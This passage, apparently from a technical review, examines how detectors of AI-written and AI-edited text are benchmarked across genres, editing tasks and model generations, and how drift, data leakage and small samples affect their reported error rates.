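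Their overall figure for lexical density, given in the main text as −3.10, is harder to accept. It is by far the largest effect of editing on any feature, and the team calls lexical density the dominant sign of editing. But the table shows four rises and one moderate fall, which can't average out to a fall that large. Unless the two calculations define the change differently, one of them is wrong, and lexical density shouldn't be used as a sign of editing until the team explains the difference.

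The conclusion about edited text also depends on which features a detector uses. EditLens, which uses the words themselves, flagged 14.6% of the most lightly edited texts as generated and 94.3% of those with edit ratios between 60% and 80%, at a threshold set to separate human from generated text. The 14 features are better than EditLens at telling edited from generated text (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.85) but worse at telling human from edited text (0.80 against 0.97).

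The feature classifier's scores may be slightly too high, because its training and test edits seem to come from the same 20 drafts. But it also distinguished about 93% of the edits of the other 980 drafts from generated text. Averaging the two methods' scores gave 0.99 for separating edited from generated text and 0.94 for separating human from edited text. EditLens alone did better on the second task.

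### Editing tasks from Wikipedia

The instructions given to a model can affect detection results as much as the genre does. Kirichenko gave models 45 tasks in three versions, ranging from a neutral brief to one with instructions to avoid typical features of AI writing, and scored the texts with four detection methods. Changing the version lowered the scores from three of the methods and raised those from the fourth, a language model used as a judge. All the texts were AI-generated, so the shifts can't be explained by a difference between human and AI authorship.

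Many benchmarks use prompts such as "Write a Wikipedia article about machine learning", but Wikipedia editors tend to use models for narrower jobs. A team from King's College London and the Wikimedia Foundation based two benchmarks on surveys of those jobs.

*WETBench* (2025) covers three writing tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. A model writes the opening paragraph of a new section, summarises an article to make its introduction, or rewrites a biased sentence in a neutral tone. For the opening paragraphs, the model receives relevant material from the web and questions about the content of the human version, so the two versions have similar content. The four generators are GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and small models from Qwen and Mistral.

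The team tested eight detectors. The two trained classifiers averaged 78% accuracy and the six zero-shot detectors 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was wider on Vietnamese text from Mistral, which often failed to follow the prompts. Its muddled paragraphs were easy for the trained classifiers, which were right 98% of the time, but the zero-shot detectors did no better than chance.

*TSM-Bench*, which the team presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, adds a fourth task, which is to continue a paragraph that a person began. It also adds GPT-4o and DeepSeek as generators, and four more detectors. The team first tried four ready-made detectors on English text from GPT-4o. These detectors were 92% to 98% accurate on whole articles written from a one-line prompt, but only 47% to 73% accurate on the editing tasks.

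The team then trained two classifiers separately for each combination of task, language and generator, and chose the best threshold for each zero-shot detector. The table gives average accuracy over the six generators:

| Task | Binoculars, English | Trained, English | Trained, Portuguese | Trained, Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an opening paragraph | 57.8% | 86.8% | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| Continue a human paragraph | 52.1% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
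| Summarise an article | 60.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Neutralise a sentence | 51.9% | 64.0% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| Neutralise a paragraph | 57.1% | 79.7% | – | – |

The task affected the trained classifiers' accuracy far more than the language did, but tasks also differ in length. In English, the classifiers were nearly 16 points more accurate on neutralised paragraphs than on single neutralised sentences. Length probably also explains part of the drop in accuracy from whole articles to editing tasks, though the team acknowledges that it didn't study this in detail.

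**Which way training transfers.** *TSM-Bench* calls text from one-line prompts generic and text from the editing tasks task-specific. In the main experiment, the team trained a classifier on one kind of GPT-4o text and tested it on the other. The three figures in each cell are for generic Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, in that order:

| Language | Trained on task-specific text, tested on generic text | Trained on generic text, tested on task-specific text |
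|---|---|---|
| English | 92.8%, 88.8%, 87.5% | 50.2%, 68.2%, 73.3% |
| Portuguese | 92.3%, 75.8%, 98.8% | 50.8%, 51.0%, 53.2% |
| Vietnamese | 80.0%, 61.8%, 96.0% | 75.8%, 50.3%, 52.0% |

Detectors trained on task-specific text transfer to generic text, but the reverse is mostly not true. In English, a classifier trained on generic Wikipedia articles did no better than guessing on the editing tasks, even though the text for both came from Wikipedia. The gap is smaller in Vietnamese, where the two directions within Wikipedia differ by only about four points.

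The likely explanation is that generic text contains easy cues. The classifier trained on generic articles relied heavily on "==" and "#", which mark section headings. Paragraphs and summaries have no headings, so those cues were missing. Training on task-specific text forces a classifier to learn subtler cues, most of which also occur in generic text.

This experiment supports training detectors on varied writing tasks, but it provides little evidence about light edits of human drafts. Its task-specific texts were opening paragraphs and summaries, and none was a person's sentence that the model had neutralised. Training on AI-edited text also may not prepare a detector for other tasks. In a separate English test, a classifier trained on neutralised sentences was 45% to 51% accurate on the other tasks, and only 59% accurate on new neutralised sentences. A classifier trained on summaries did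 much better on opening paragraphs (83%) and continued paragraphs (74%), but was only 60% accurate on neutralised sentences.

### Three remedies

If every genre in the training data has the same ratio of AI to human texts, knowing the genre doesn't help a classifier guess the label. The genres can differ in size, so a corpus can have 15,000 human reviews and 500 human legal letters. The ratio also needn't be one to one. For example, with five genres, 500 human drafts in each and four writing tasks, a developer needs 2,500 human texts and 10,000 AI versions, which is a ratio of four to one in every genre. The AI versions cost about a cent each, so the human texts are the main expense, especially in genres that people rarely publish.

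With a balanced mix of genres, users of the detector don't have to identify a text's genre and risk getting it wrong. Some evidence also suggests that variety helps. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLMs for AI Text Detection* (Reforgiato Recupero, 2025) reports that language models trained on several genres matched or beat earlier methods on unseen sources. But balance doesn't make error rates equal across genres. Human-written abstracts may still score higher than human-written news, in which case a single threshold will wrongly flag more of the abstracts.

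**Separate thresholds for each genre** can make detectors more accurate. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared 15 detectors on 9,600 texts, first with one threshold for all genres and then with one for each. Binoculars' accuracy rose from 72.0% to 84.7%. The accuracy of ImBD, which the team had trained on texts from the same genres, rose from 72.8% to 92.0%. ImBD could evidently separate human from AI text within a genre, but its scores weren't comparable between genres.

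These gains are the most that separate thresholds could achieve, because the team chose every threshold using the correct labels of the test texts. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that compares genres, tasks and models, also sets its thresholds this way. In practice, each genre needs enough human calibration texts of its own, so ten genres need roughly ten times as many as one. If a genre has few texts, its threshold may depend on a handful of odd documents.

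Using a different threshold for each genre also requires classifying texts by genre, and mistakes change the error rates. Suppose the threshold for abstracts gives a 1% false positive rate, but the lower threshold for news would flag 12% of human abstracts. If software mistakes 5% of abstracts for news, the false positive rate on abstracts becomes 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12%, or 1.55%. Mistaking news for abstracts mainly causes the detector to miss AI-written news. When the genre is unclear, the safest choice is the highest threshold among the plausible genres, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the target but misses more AI text. Writers shouldn't choose the genre themselves, since anyone trying to hide AI use would pick the one with the highest threshold.

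*MoSEs* (2025) estimates a threshold for each text from its style and other measurable properties, instead of using fixed genres. This suits texts that fall between genres, such as a blog post about a research paper. But it needs labelled examples of similar texts, and a model that changes a text's style may also change the threshold.

**Training with one genre left out** mainly shows how a detector will do on a kind of writing it hasn't seen. The developer trains on all genres but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each genre. This needs no extra texts, but ten genres need ten training runs. EditLens's moderate drop on unseen email is one such result. Su and colleagues made a harder version with EU laws, emails and consumer complaints that four unfamiliar models had rewritten. When they trained ImBD on two of these genres and tested it on the third, its average accuracy was only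 65% to 68%. Their own detector, which hadn't trained on any of the three, scored 91% to 94% on average, but about 85% on email for every model.

Leaving a genre out of training is a harder test when that genre differs more from those that remain. A developer may learn little about how a detector will perform on legal letters by leaving out BBC news while keeping CNN, or leaving out Reddit stories while keeping Reddit answers. Wrong genre labels also make the test easier, because they leave texts of the omitted genre in the training set. ImBD would probably do worse on a new genre than in Su and colleagues' tests, because they chose its thresholds using labels from the omitted genre.

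The best remedy depends on whether the user knows what kind of text is coming. A journal that receives only abstracts, or an admissions office that receives only essays, can set a threshold for that genre, with almost no risk of using one meant for another. It may also have old texts to test the threshold on, as Isley and colleagues did with admissions essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate on those essays rose about tenfold when they also counted its "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones. Developers of a general-purpose detector for the web can't count on having such an archive or knowing the genre. For them, a balanced mix of genres with varied writing tasks is the better choice, and leaving whole genres out of training gives a more realistic estimate of how the detector will do on new ones.

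## How drift arises, and what sorting by era shows

A detector calibrated in 2024 may still use the same threshold in 2026, but by then people are using other models, and some patterns from those models' output may have entered what people write themselves. This drift can make published error rates wrong even if they were accurate when measured.

Drift can come from changes in how models write, how people write, or what people use models for. A new model mainly affects the false negative rate, because its texts may look less like AI text than those of older models. It can't change a fixed detector's scores on human-written text. Changes in human writing affect the false positive rate, which rises if people begin to write more like the AI texts in the training data.

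The false negative rate also tends to rise when people switch from generating texts with models to having models correct their own writing, because detectors miss light corrections more often than AI-generated texts. Wikipedia's March 2026 rule could cause this shift, since it lets editors ask a model to correct their own writing but not to write an article. Where the rules allow AI editing, edited texts count as human, so a move towards heavier editing raises the false positive rate instead.

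Texts can also get longer or shorter over time. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the share of web pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% in January 2019 to 54.3% in August 2026. Detectors work better on longer texts, so this change alone should lead the same detector to catch a slightly larger share of AI pages at the end of that period.

### How models' favourite words have changed

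Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists the words that models overused in three periods, which it associates with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5. This table groups the words by how long they stayed on the lists:

| Period on the lists | Words |
|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 only | delve, tapestry, testament, boasts, meticulous, intricate, interplay, landscape, garner, valuable, key, additionally |
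| 2023 to mid-2025 | pivotal, crucial, vibrant, underscore, enduring, bolstered |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 only | fostering, align with |
| Mid-2024 onwards | showcasing, highlighting, enhance |
| All three periods | emphasizing |

"Delve" was the best-known sign of ChatGPT in 2023 and early 2024. It became less common later in 2024 and dropped off sharply in 2025. The newest list has only four such words, though according to the guide, recent models stress a subject's media coverage more than earlier ones did. The list may be short because newer models have fewer obviously overused words, or because volunteers have had less time to find them.

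A count of such words can go out of date in the same way. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study from the Pew Research Center, counted 27 words that models favour on web pages published after ChatGPT's release. Nineteen of the 27 are on the Wikipedia guide's list for 2023 to mid-2024. The team also counted em dashes:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | 2026 |
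|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 27 words | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |

Use of the 27 words more than doubled in a year and then levelled off, while use of em dashes was steady until early 2025 and then nearly doubled. Newer models probably use these words less and em dashes more, so tracking only the words could make it look as if AI writing stopped spreading in 2024. The figure for early 2023 is the least reliable, because it covers only pages from the first few months after ChatGPT's release.

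### Whether people have started to write like models

It is hard to tell from published text whether people are picking up models' phrasing. If "underscore" becomes more common in news articles, journalists may have adopted the word or may be using a chatbot. Speech is better evidence, since people can't paste a chatbot's answer into a conversation. Wikipedia's guide cites a 2024 study that found a significant LLM influence on spoken content, including conversational podcasts. But some speakers may have been reading from notes that a model wrote, and people don't write exactly as they speak, so the study's finding doesn't show how much any detector's false positive rate has risen.

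The guide notes that some writers also change their style to sound less like AI and avoid accusations of using it, as Sally McGraw did when she gave up em dashes. This might lower the false positive rate.

### Tests across model generations

A test on new models is easier to run, because developers can generate text of known origin on the day a model comes out. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained small classifiers on sentences from research abstracts. They trained each classifier on human sentences and AI sentences from only one of five models: Llama 3.3, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.5. They ran GPT 5.5, a 2026 model, at an extra-high reasoning setting.

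The classifiers nearly always detected more than 89% of sentences from the model they were trained on. But the one trained on Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, detected only 55% of sentences from gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model OpenAI released eight months later. Classifiers also did poorly when trained on GPT 5.5 and tested on the other models, or vice versa.

A model's age matters less than its similarity to the models in the training data. Ren and colleagues measured how often a simple classifier confused sentences from each pair of models. This confusion rate correlated at 0.755 with how well detectors transferred between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro is newer than Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next, but its sentences overlap with theirs, so detectors trained on either did fairly well on it. Detector performance also dropped less among five Gemini models from different generations.

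In the same work, Ren and colleagues also tested a commercial detector, Pangram 3.2. Soon after OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on 5 March 2026, they prompted it to summarise each of 100 abstracts from 2010, write a new abstract from the summary and check the grammar. Pangram classified only 34% of the results as AI or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models' versions of the same abstracts and made no mistakes on the originals. Pangram's developer reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT 5.4's texts. With 100 abstracts, the true figure for this kind of text could be about 25% to 44%, so chance can't explain the disagreement. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length and their unusual prompt may be responsible.

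This problem also affects predictability detectors, even though they don't learn from AI examples. Fast-DetectGPT reliably recognised whole abstracts by Llama 3.3, but its AUROC on those by GPT 5.5 was below 0.5. This means it tended to give the human abstracts higher AI scores, and moving the threshold doesn't correct that reversed ranking.

The 55% result is close to a worst case, since the classifier had to label single sentences and was trained on text from only one model. EditLens was trained on text from three models, and its accuracy fell only moderately on Llama 3.3. But Llama 3.3 is older than the models in the EditLens training data, so that result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a newer one.

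### Text age as a misleading cue

Most corpora take their human texts from before November 2022 and their AI texts from models released later. A classifier can then get the labels right by recognising recent language, without learning much about AI. Here is an invented classifier with two features:

probability of AI = σ(−2 + a × AI style + e × recent language)

In the training data, every human text has a value of 0 for both features, and every AI text has a value of 1 for both. The data can therefore determine only the sum of the weights a and e. If the sum is 4, human texts get a probability of 12% and AI texts get 88%, however the 4 is divided. A text written by a person in 2026 has recent language but no AI style, so it gets 27% if e is 1 and 73% if e is 3. A developer can't tell which of these classifiers they have from a test set with the same gap in age.

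Mirroring old texts removes differences in topic and length, and details such as an old room price also match if the prompt includes them. But the model still writes with the vocabulary and punctuation of its own time, and the corpus has no human writing from 2026. AI-edited samples help a little more, because a lightly edited 2015 draft keeps most of its old wording but is labelled as AI.

Ren and colleagues tested how much of the problem remains after mirroring. They imagined that LLMs had become common just after 2010, leaving developers with no reliable human text from later years. They trained a classifier on abstracts from 2010 and AI versions of abstracts, then tested it on human abstracts from 2010 to 2020. Its false positive rate on single sentences rose from 14.1% to 26.6%. LLMs can't have caused the rise, because hardly anyone was writing abstracts with them by 2020.

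Both rates are high because a single sentence gives a classifier little information, so the change between them matters more than their level. Some of the change may come from subject matter, since machine learning made up a much larger share of arXiv in 2020 than in 2010. Abstracts also grew from an average of 5.8 sentences to 7.0, though a classifier that sees one sentence at a time can't use that directly.

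Drift in human writing can also distort estimates of how common AI text is. Ren and colleagues tested a widely used method that estimates the share of AI sentences in a collection from its word frequencies. With human text from 2010 as the reference, the method estimated an AI share of 2.3% for abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% for those from 2020, though the true shares were close to zero. A study using this method on text from a long period could report a large rise in AI use that never happened.

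Large commercial classifiers may be less affected by drift. On abstracts from 2023 and 2025, Pangram 3.3.2's estimate of AI use was close to that of a method designed to adjust for drift, while the team's ordinary classifiers, trained on 2020 text, estimated an increase more than three times as large. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pangram's earlier failure on GPT 5.4, the newest model in that test, also suggests that it doesn't simply flag recent language.

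### Old thresholds on new text

To estimate how much new text is AI-written, researchers often run a detector on old text, treat its flag rate there as the false positive rate, and subtract that from the flag rate on new text. The flag rate on new text is p × r + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of AI texts, r is the detector's recall and f is its false positive rate on new human writing. If f is the same for old and new writing, the subtraction leaves p × (r − f), which underestimates p. If the detector flags new human writing more often than old, the estimate can be too high.

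Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used this method early on in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They set the thresholds of GPTZero and Binoculars to flag about 1% of English articles from before March 2022, then ran both on 2,909 articles created in August 2024. GPTZero flagged 156 (5.4%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). They subtracted 1 percentage point from GPTZero's figure to get an estimate of at least 4.4%. However, GPTZero had flagged 39 of the 2,965 older articles (1.3%), so the estimate should be nearer 4%.

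Tilman Bayer criticises the comparison in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, published in the *Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Bayer points out that the old articles came from Wikipedia's source files, while Brooks and colleagues took the new ones from its displayed pages and cleaned them differently. Detectors can be sensitive to small differences in formatting. Bayer also doubts that the two sets of articles are similar enough for the same false positive rate to apply.

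Brooks and colleagues partly anticipated this second objection. They found a similar mix of subjects in both sets, and slightly higher AI scores for old articles with more edits, which suggests that years of polishing had, if anything, raised the false positive rate for old articles. This answers the worry about polishing, but the sets also differed in other ways. The old articles had survived long enough to be in a 2022 collection, whereas the new ones included advertisements and one-sided political pages that volunteers later deleted. Advertisements may well get higher AI scores than ordinary articles even when people wrote both.

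The overlap between the detectors is better evidence that many of the flags were right. If their flags on the new articles had been unrelated, they would have had about five flagged articles in common, but they had 45. They had none in common among the old articles. A change in formatting could have affected both detectors, and editors had described three of the 45 articles as translations, but neither easily explains so large an overlap.

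Drift in human style is also too slow to explain the whole rise. To do so, it would have had to raise the false positive rate from about 1% to 5.4% in two and a half years. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift as large as the one Ren and colleagues measured between 2010 and 2020 would raise a 1% rate only to about 3%. AI use on Wikipedia had therefore almost certainly grown by August 2024, but the estimate of 4.4% is much less certain.

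For Pew's study of web pages, Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots, dated January 2021 to July 2026, in Common Crawl, a public web archive. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, the released 3-billion-parameter version of EditLens. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot, and 35% of the pages in that snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

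According to its methodology for the study, Pew Research Center chose a threshold score of 0.2 because it gave results close to those of Pangram 3.3, the company's commercial detector. The two agreed on 96% of pages in a comparison, but most pages are human, so chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. Pew didn't use old pages to set the threshold, but they still provide a baseline. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Pew treats these flags as mostly mistakes. Reading the rise from 1% to 10% as growth in AI text requires assuming, as Brooks and colleagues did, that the detector wrongly flags new human writing about as often as old.

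For the web as a whole, the assumption doesn't have to be exactly right. Even if the false positive rate had tripled to 3%, most of the 10% would remain. The 35% figure depends on it more, because all of those pages are new. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read, and their false positive rate may differ from the 1% for old pages in general. Still, that rate would have to be enormous to explain 35%. The assumption matters most for the groups with few flags:

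| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% |

If the false positive rate doubled, that could account for the whole rise on .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure for 2026 is also based on only about five flagged pages out of 669. These results show that government and university sites have a much lower rate of AI text than commercial sites, but not that their rate has risen.

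**Allowing the error rates to change.** *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses the same archive and open detector, and treats 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as human text. A threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. To check whether the flagged pages were false positives or early AI text, the researchers ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

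The researchers correct their estimates for these errors by language, length and type of website. They also allow the false positive rate and recall to shift once after 2021. A shift of the size they consider likely would move a 4.5% false positive rate to between about 2.8% and 7.2%. Allowing for a shift is more realistic than assuming none, but the range is a judgement. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in recall from a change in the amount of AI text using the data alone, so they rely on their assumptions to separate the two.

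The second team estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, more than three times Pew's 10% for English pages a month earlier. Drift can't explain this gap, because both teams studied almost the same period. Missed AI text can't explain much of it either. If Pew's detector had a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of about 72% (the open detector's recall on benchmarks of fully AI-generated English text), Pew's corrected estimate would be about 13%. The second team counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and its version of the detector also flagged more old pages. Differences in thresholds and in how the teams extracted text probably account for much of the gap.

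### What developers can do about drift

**Retraining on new models** clearly reduces the amount of AI text a detector misses. Pangram did much better on GPT 5.4's abstracts after it released version 3.3.2 in May 2026, about two months after the model came out. New training text costs little, so it makes sense to retrain when important models appear rather than at fixed intervals. A developer could have each new model write 300 mirrors and run them through the current detector. If the detector catches about 90%, 300 mirrors are enough to measure the rate to within three or four percentage points, which is accurate enough to decide whether to retrain. A retrained classifier gives different scores, so it needs a new threshold. Adding AI text does not fix the lack of recent human text.

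**Keeping old samples** matters because old AI text stays online and some people go on using old models. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on one model at a time from the benchmark RAID. The table shows the share of each model's texts that they caught:

| Trained on | GPT-2 | MPT | MPT-chat | Llama-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 97% | 78% | 74% |
| MPT | 85% | 99% | 42% | 47% |
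| MPT-chat | 46% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-chat | 55% | 41% | 90% | 100% |

A developer who replaced GPT-2's training texts with Llama-chat's would catch 55% of GPT-2 texts instead of all of them. The table also shows that the kind of model can matter more than its age. GPT-2 and MPT continue a text, while the chat versions were trained to answer requests. A classifier trained on GPT-2, from 2019, does much better on MPT than on MPT-chat, although both date from 2023. A corpus should therefore keep samples from each kind of model, but it may not need every version. The experiment doesn't show how many old samples are enough.

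**Splitting tests by date** reveals drift that a random split hides. A random split puts texts from every period in both the training and test sets, so the detector is never tested on text from a period later than its training data. In the experiment with abstracts, a test on 2010 text alone would have given a false positive rate of 14.1% and would not have revealed the later rise to 26.6%. Developers can split AI text by the model's release date. They can split human text by the date it was written, but only up to 2022 unless they have good evidence that later writing is human.

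Sorting results by year can also help distinguish gradual human drift from the arrival of chatbots. Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero on 8,326 press releases from United Nations country teams. The share with an AI score of at least 0.5 was under 1% in every year from 2013 to 2021, then rose to 1.6% in 2022, 12.5% in 2023 and as much as 20% in 2024. Human style is unlikely to have stayed so steady for nine years and then changed so suddenly. However, some of the flagged releases may be machine translations.

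As a remedy, Ren and colleagues propose **adapting to unlabelled text**. Their method trains a classifier on known AI text and a mixed batch of recent, unlabelled texts. The AI texts in the batch tend to resemble one another, which helps the classifier find them. In the test on abstracts from 2010 to 2020, this kept the false positive rate at about 10% throughout, which is still far too high for accusing anyone. The version trained without any labelled human text was also worse at recognising AI text. The method needs a large batch of similar texts, which a teacher with one suspicious essay doesn't have.

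Running each new version of a detector on a **fixed set of human texts** is a good way to compare versions under the same conditions. Rajendhran and colleagues ran four detectors on 10,000 web pages that C4 had collected in April 2019. Their own IdeaLens flagged one page, and the other three flagged none. One of those three was the 3-billion-parameter EditLens, the same model that flagged about 1% of old pages for Pew and 4.5% of old English-only pages in the other web study. C4's makers filtered out much of the clutter on web pages, which may have made its texts easier to classify. The threshold may also have been unusually strict, because Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that some of their recent "human" documents are probably AI-written. The false positive rate on a fixed set may therefore not apply to other texts.

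A fixed set also can't reveal drift in human writing, because an unchanged detector will give the same results on the same texts every year, however much people's style has changed. To track that drift, a developer has to add new writing each year, with good evidence that no model was involved, and compare it with the earlier batches.

With 2,000 new supervised texts a year, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3% would increase the number of flags from about 20 to about 60, too large a change to attribute to chance. A rise from 0.01% to 0.03% would probably go unnoticed, with no flags in either year.

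## How a detector is tested on a corpus

Many texts in a corpus of LLM edits are versions of one another, so leakage can occur between the training and test sets even if no text appears in both.

### Dividing the texts

Suppose a corpus contains the hotel guest's review, its mirror and three edited versions. These five texts should all go in either the training set or the test set. If a script instead assigns each text at random, with an 80% chance of training, then a text in the test set has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one of the other four in the training set.

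A classifier can then use details it saw in training, such as the late train and the bags, instead of style. This can raise or lower its test score, depending on the labels in the training set. If the training set has two polished versions of the review, labelled AI-edited, the classifier can label a third correctly from the shared details. If it has only the guest's original, labelled human, the same details push the classifier towards labelling a polished version human, and the test score understates the detector's accuracy.

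In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overlap in a corpus of Reddit posts, where 113,081 of the 262,276 records are altered copies of other posts. After an ordinary random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an original post with a training record. Software that detects similar wording flagged 29.1% of the test records as near-duplicates, but 30% of the records it did not flag were also related to a training record. Boulila and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hammad and Rababah in which macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when similar data was split by original post and examples were no longer duplicated before the split.

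Neither study is about AI text, but an LLM edit is also an altered copy. A thorough rewrite may share too few words with its draft for such software to match them, so every version of a draft needs to carry the same identifier.

Removing near-duplicates is worthwhile because the same press release can enter a corpus twice under different identifiers. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) drops any training text that shares a run of 30 tokens with a test text.

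Duplicates make a corpus look larger than it is, but they don't always inflate detectors' scores. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found that the benchmark M4 lists 15,000 human research abstracts but has only about 3,000 different ones, because each is stored once for each of five models. When they kept all copies of a text on the same side of the train-test split in ten datasets, the average macro-F1 fell by only 0.005 for one classifier and 0.006 for another. On M4's abstracts alone, one classifier's score fell from 0.740 to 0.687, which they attribute to ordinary variation between training runs.

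A clue that appears in both the training and test texts does more damage, and no way of dividing the texts removes it. In M4, every human abstract contains a double space left over from the original files, but only 2.2% of the AI abstracts do. Classifiers whose input kept such spacing had a macro-F1 of at least 0.995 on M4 and two related sets of abstracts. On four benchmarks without this clue they scored 0.333, the same as a program that gives every text the same label. Standardising the formatting before training raised that to 0.652. DetectRL has a similar flaw. According to *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, 98.5% of its texts by Claude contain simple giveaways such as "Sure! Here is".

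**Edit prompts** also need dividing between the training and test sets. Thai and colleagues divided them one by one, which left near-synonyms in both sets. A stricter test would keep a whole kind of edit out of training, such as all 32 prompts that ask for concision. Developers can combine any of these rules with a split by date to reveal drift.

Public test texts can also leak into training data without any mistake by the tester. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, found leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. In its own experiment on finding software flaws, F1 rose almost linearly as more of the test set was added to the training data. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) acknowledges that entrants may have trained on the human texts in its test set, which came from public collections, but considers this unlikely to matter because the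 AI texts were secret. But memorised human texts would still make the threshold too low, which would overstate how much AI text a detector catches.

General-purpose chatbots now work well as detectors, but their training data may include whole benchmarks. Desai and colleagues checked for this with 200 stories that postdate the models' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorization explains little of the chatbots' success.

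### How many texts a test needs

If a detector's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n unrelated human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a detector flags none of n human texts, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no false alarms in 300 texts, the true rate may still be about 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 texts. A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the developer then needs about 4,700 texts to reach 0.1%.

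A good detector can easily fail to reach this bound. If its actual false positive rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 3,000 human texts. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

Such low rates matter because even a 1% false-positive rate can make half of all flags wrong where AI use is rare. But setting a separate bound for each kind of writing takes many texts. Ten genres in four eras make 40 groups, and a bound of 0.1% in each takes 120,000 human texts. Old texts cost little, but if one era comes after ChatGPT, it needs 30,000 texts with good evidence of human authorship. At the earlier estimate of £5 per supervised text, paying the writers would cost £150,000. A bound of 1% in every group needs only 12,000 texts, 3,000 of them recent.

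Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so among 40 groups, about two could have a true rate above the published bound.

**Many edits of one draft** give less information than the same number of edits of different drafts. If a draft is unusually formal, a detector may catch all its edited versions, and the tenth success adds little to the first. A standard formula estimates how many unrelated texts would be equally informative:

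effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

GEN's 273,420 analysed edits come from only 980 drafts, with 279 versions of each. If the correlation between a detector's results on two versions of the same draft is 0.1, these edits give about as much information as 9,500 unrelated texts. If the correlation is 0.5, the equivalent is about 1,950.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the American journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. They kept each abstract and all its rewrites on the same side of the train-test split. To calculate margins of error across the models, they repeatedly drew random samples of papers, including all 23 rewrites each time they drew a paper.

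Human texts can also be related. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages, five from each of 99 writers. If a detector flags none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.6% if the passages are unrelated, but about 3% if a writer's five passages always get the same verdict. The true bound is probably in between. One detector, Originality.ai, flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, which could have come from anywhere from four to 16 writers.

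**Small groups can borrow strength** from similar ones. A simple version of the method adds imaginary texts that have the average false positive rate of similar genres:

adjusted rate = (k + w × a) ÷ (n + w)

Here k is the number of flags among n texts, a is the average rate in the similar genres, and w is the number of imaginary texts. Suppose a detector flags 4 of 200 legal letters, and its rate on other formal letters is 0.5%. With w at 400, the estimate drops from 2% to 1%. With 40 flags among 2,000 letters, it would drop only to 1.75%, because the real texts then outnumber the imaginary ones. The less the rates differ between genres, the larger w should be.

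This method can hide a real difference between genres. In a test by Kirichenko that left out 18 groups of Russian texts one at a time, the median false positive rate was 3.8%, but the rate on web copy written for search engines was 31%. If a developer had only 20 such texts and the detector flagged six, adding 100 imaginary texts at 3.8% would lower the estimate from 30% to about 8%. The raw counts should therefore always appear beside the adjusted rates.

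### Setting the threshold and reporting both errors

A score of 0.5 means different things for different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces the false positive rates of eight detectors on the benchmark RAID. At a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars flagged none of the human texts and GLTR flagged 99.3%. At 0.95, GLTR flagged 0.05%, while LLMDet still flagged 75.3%.

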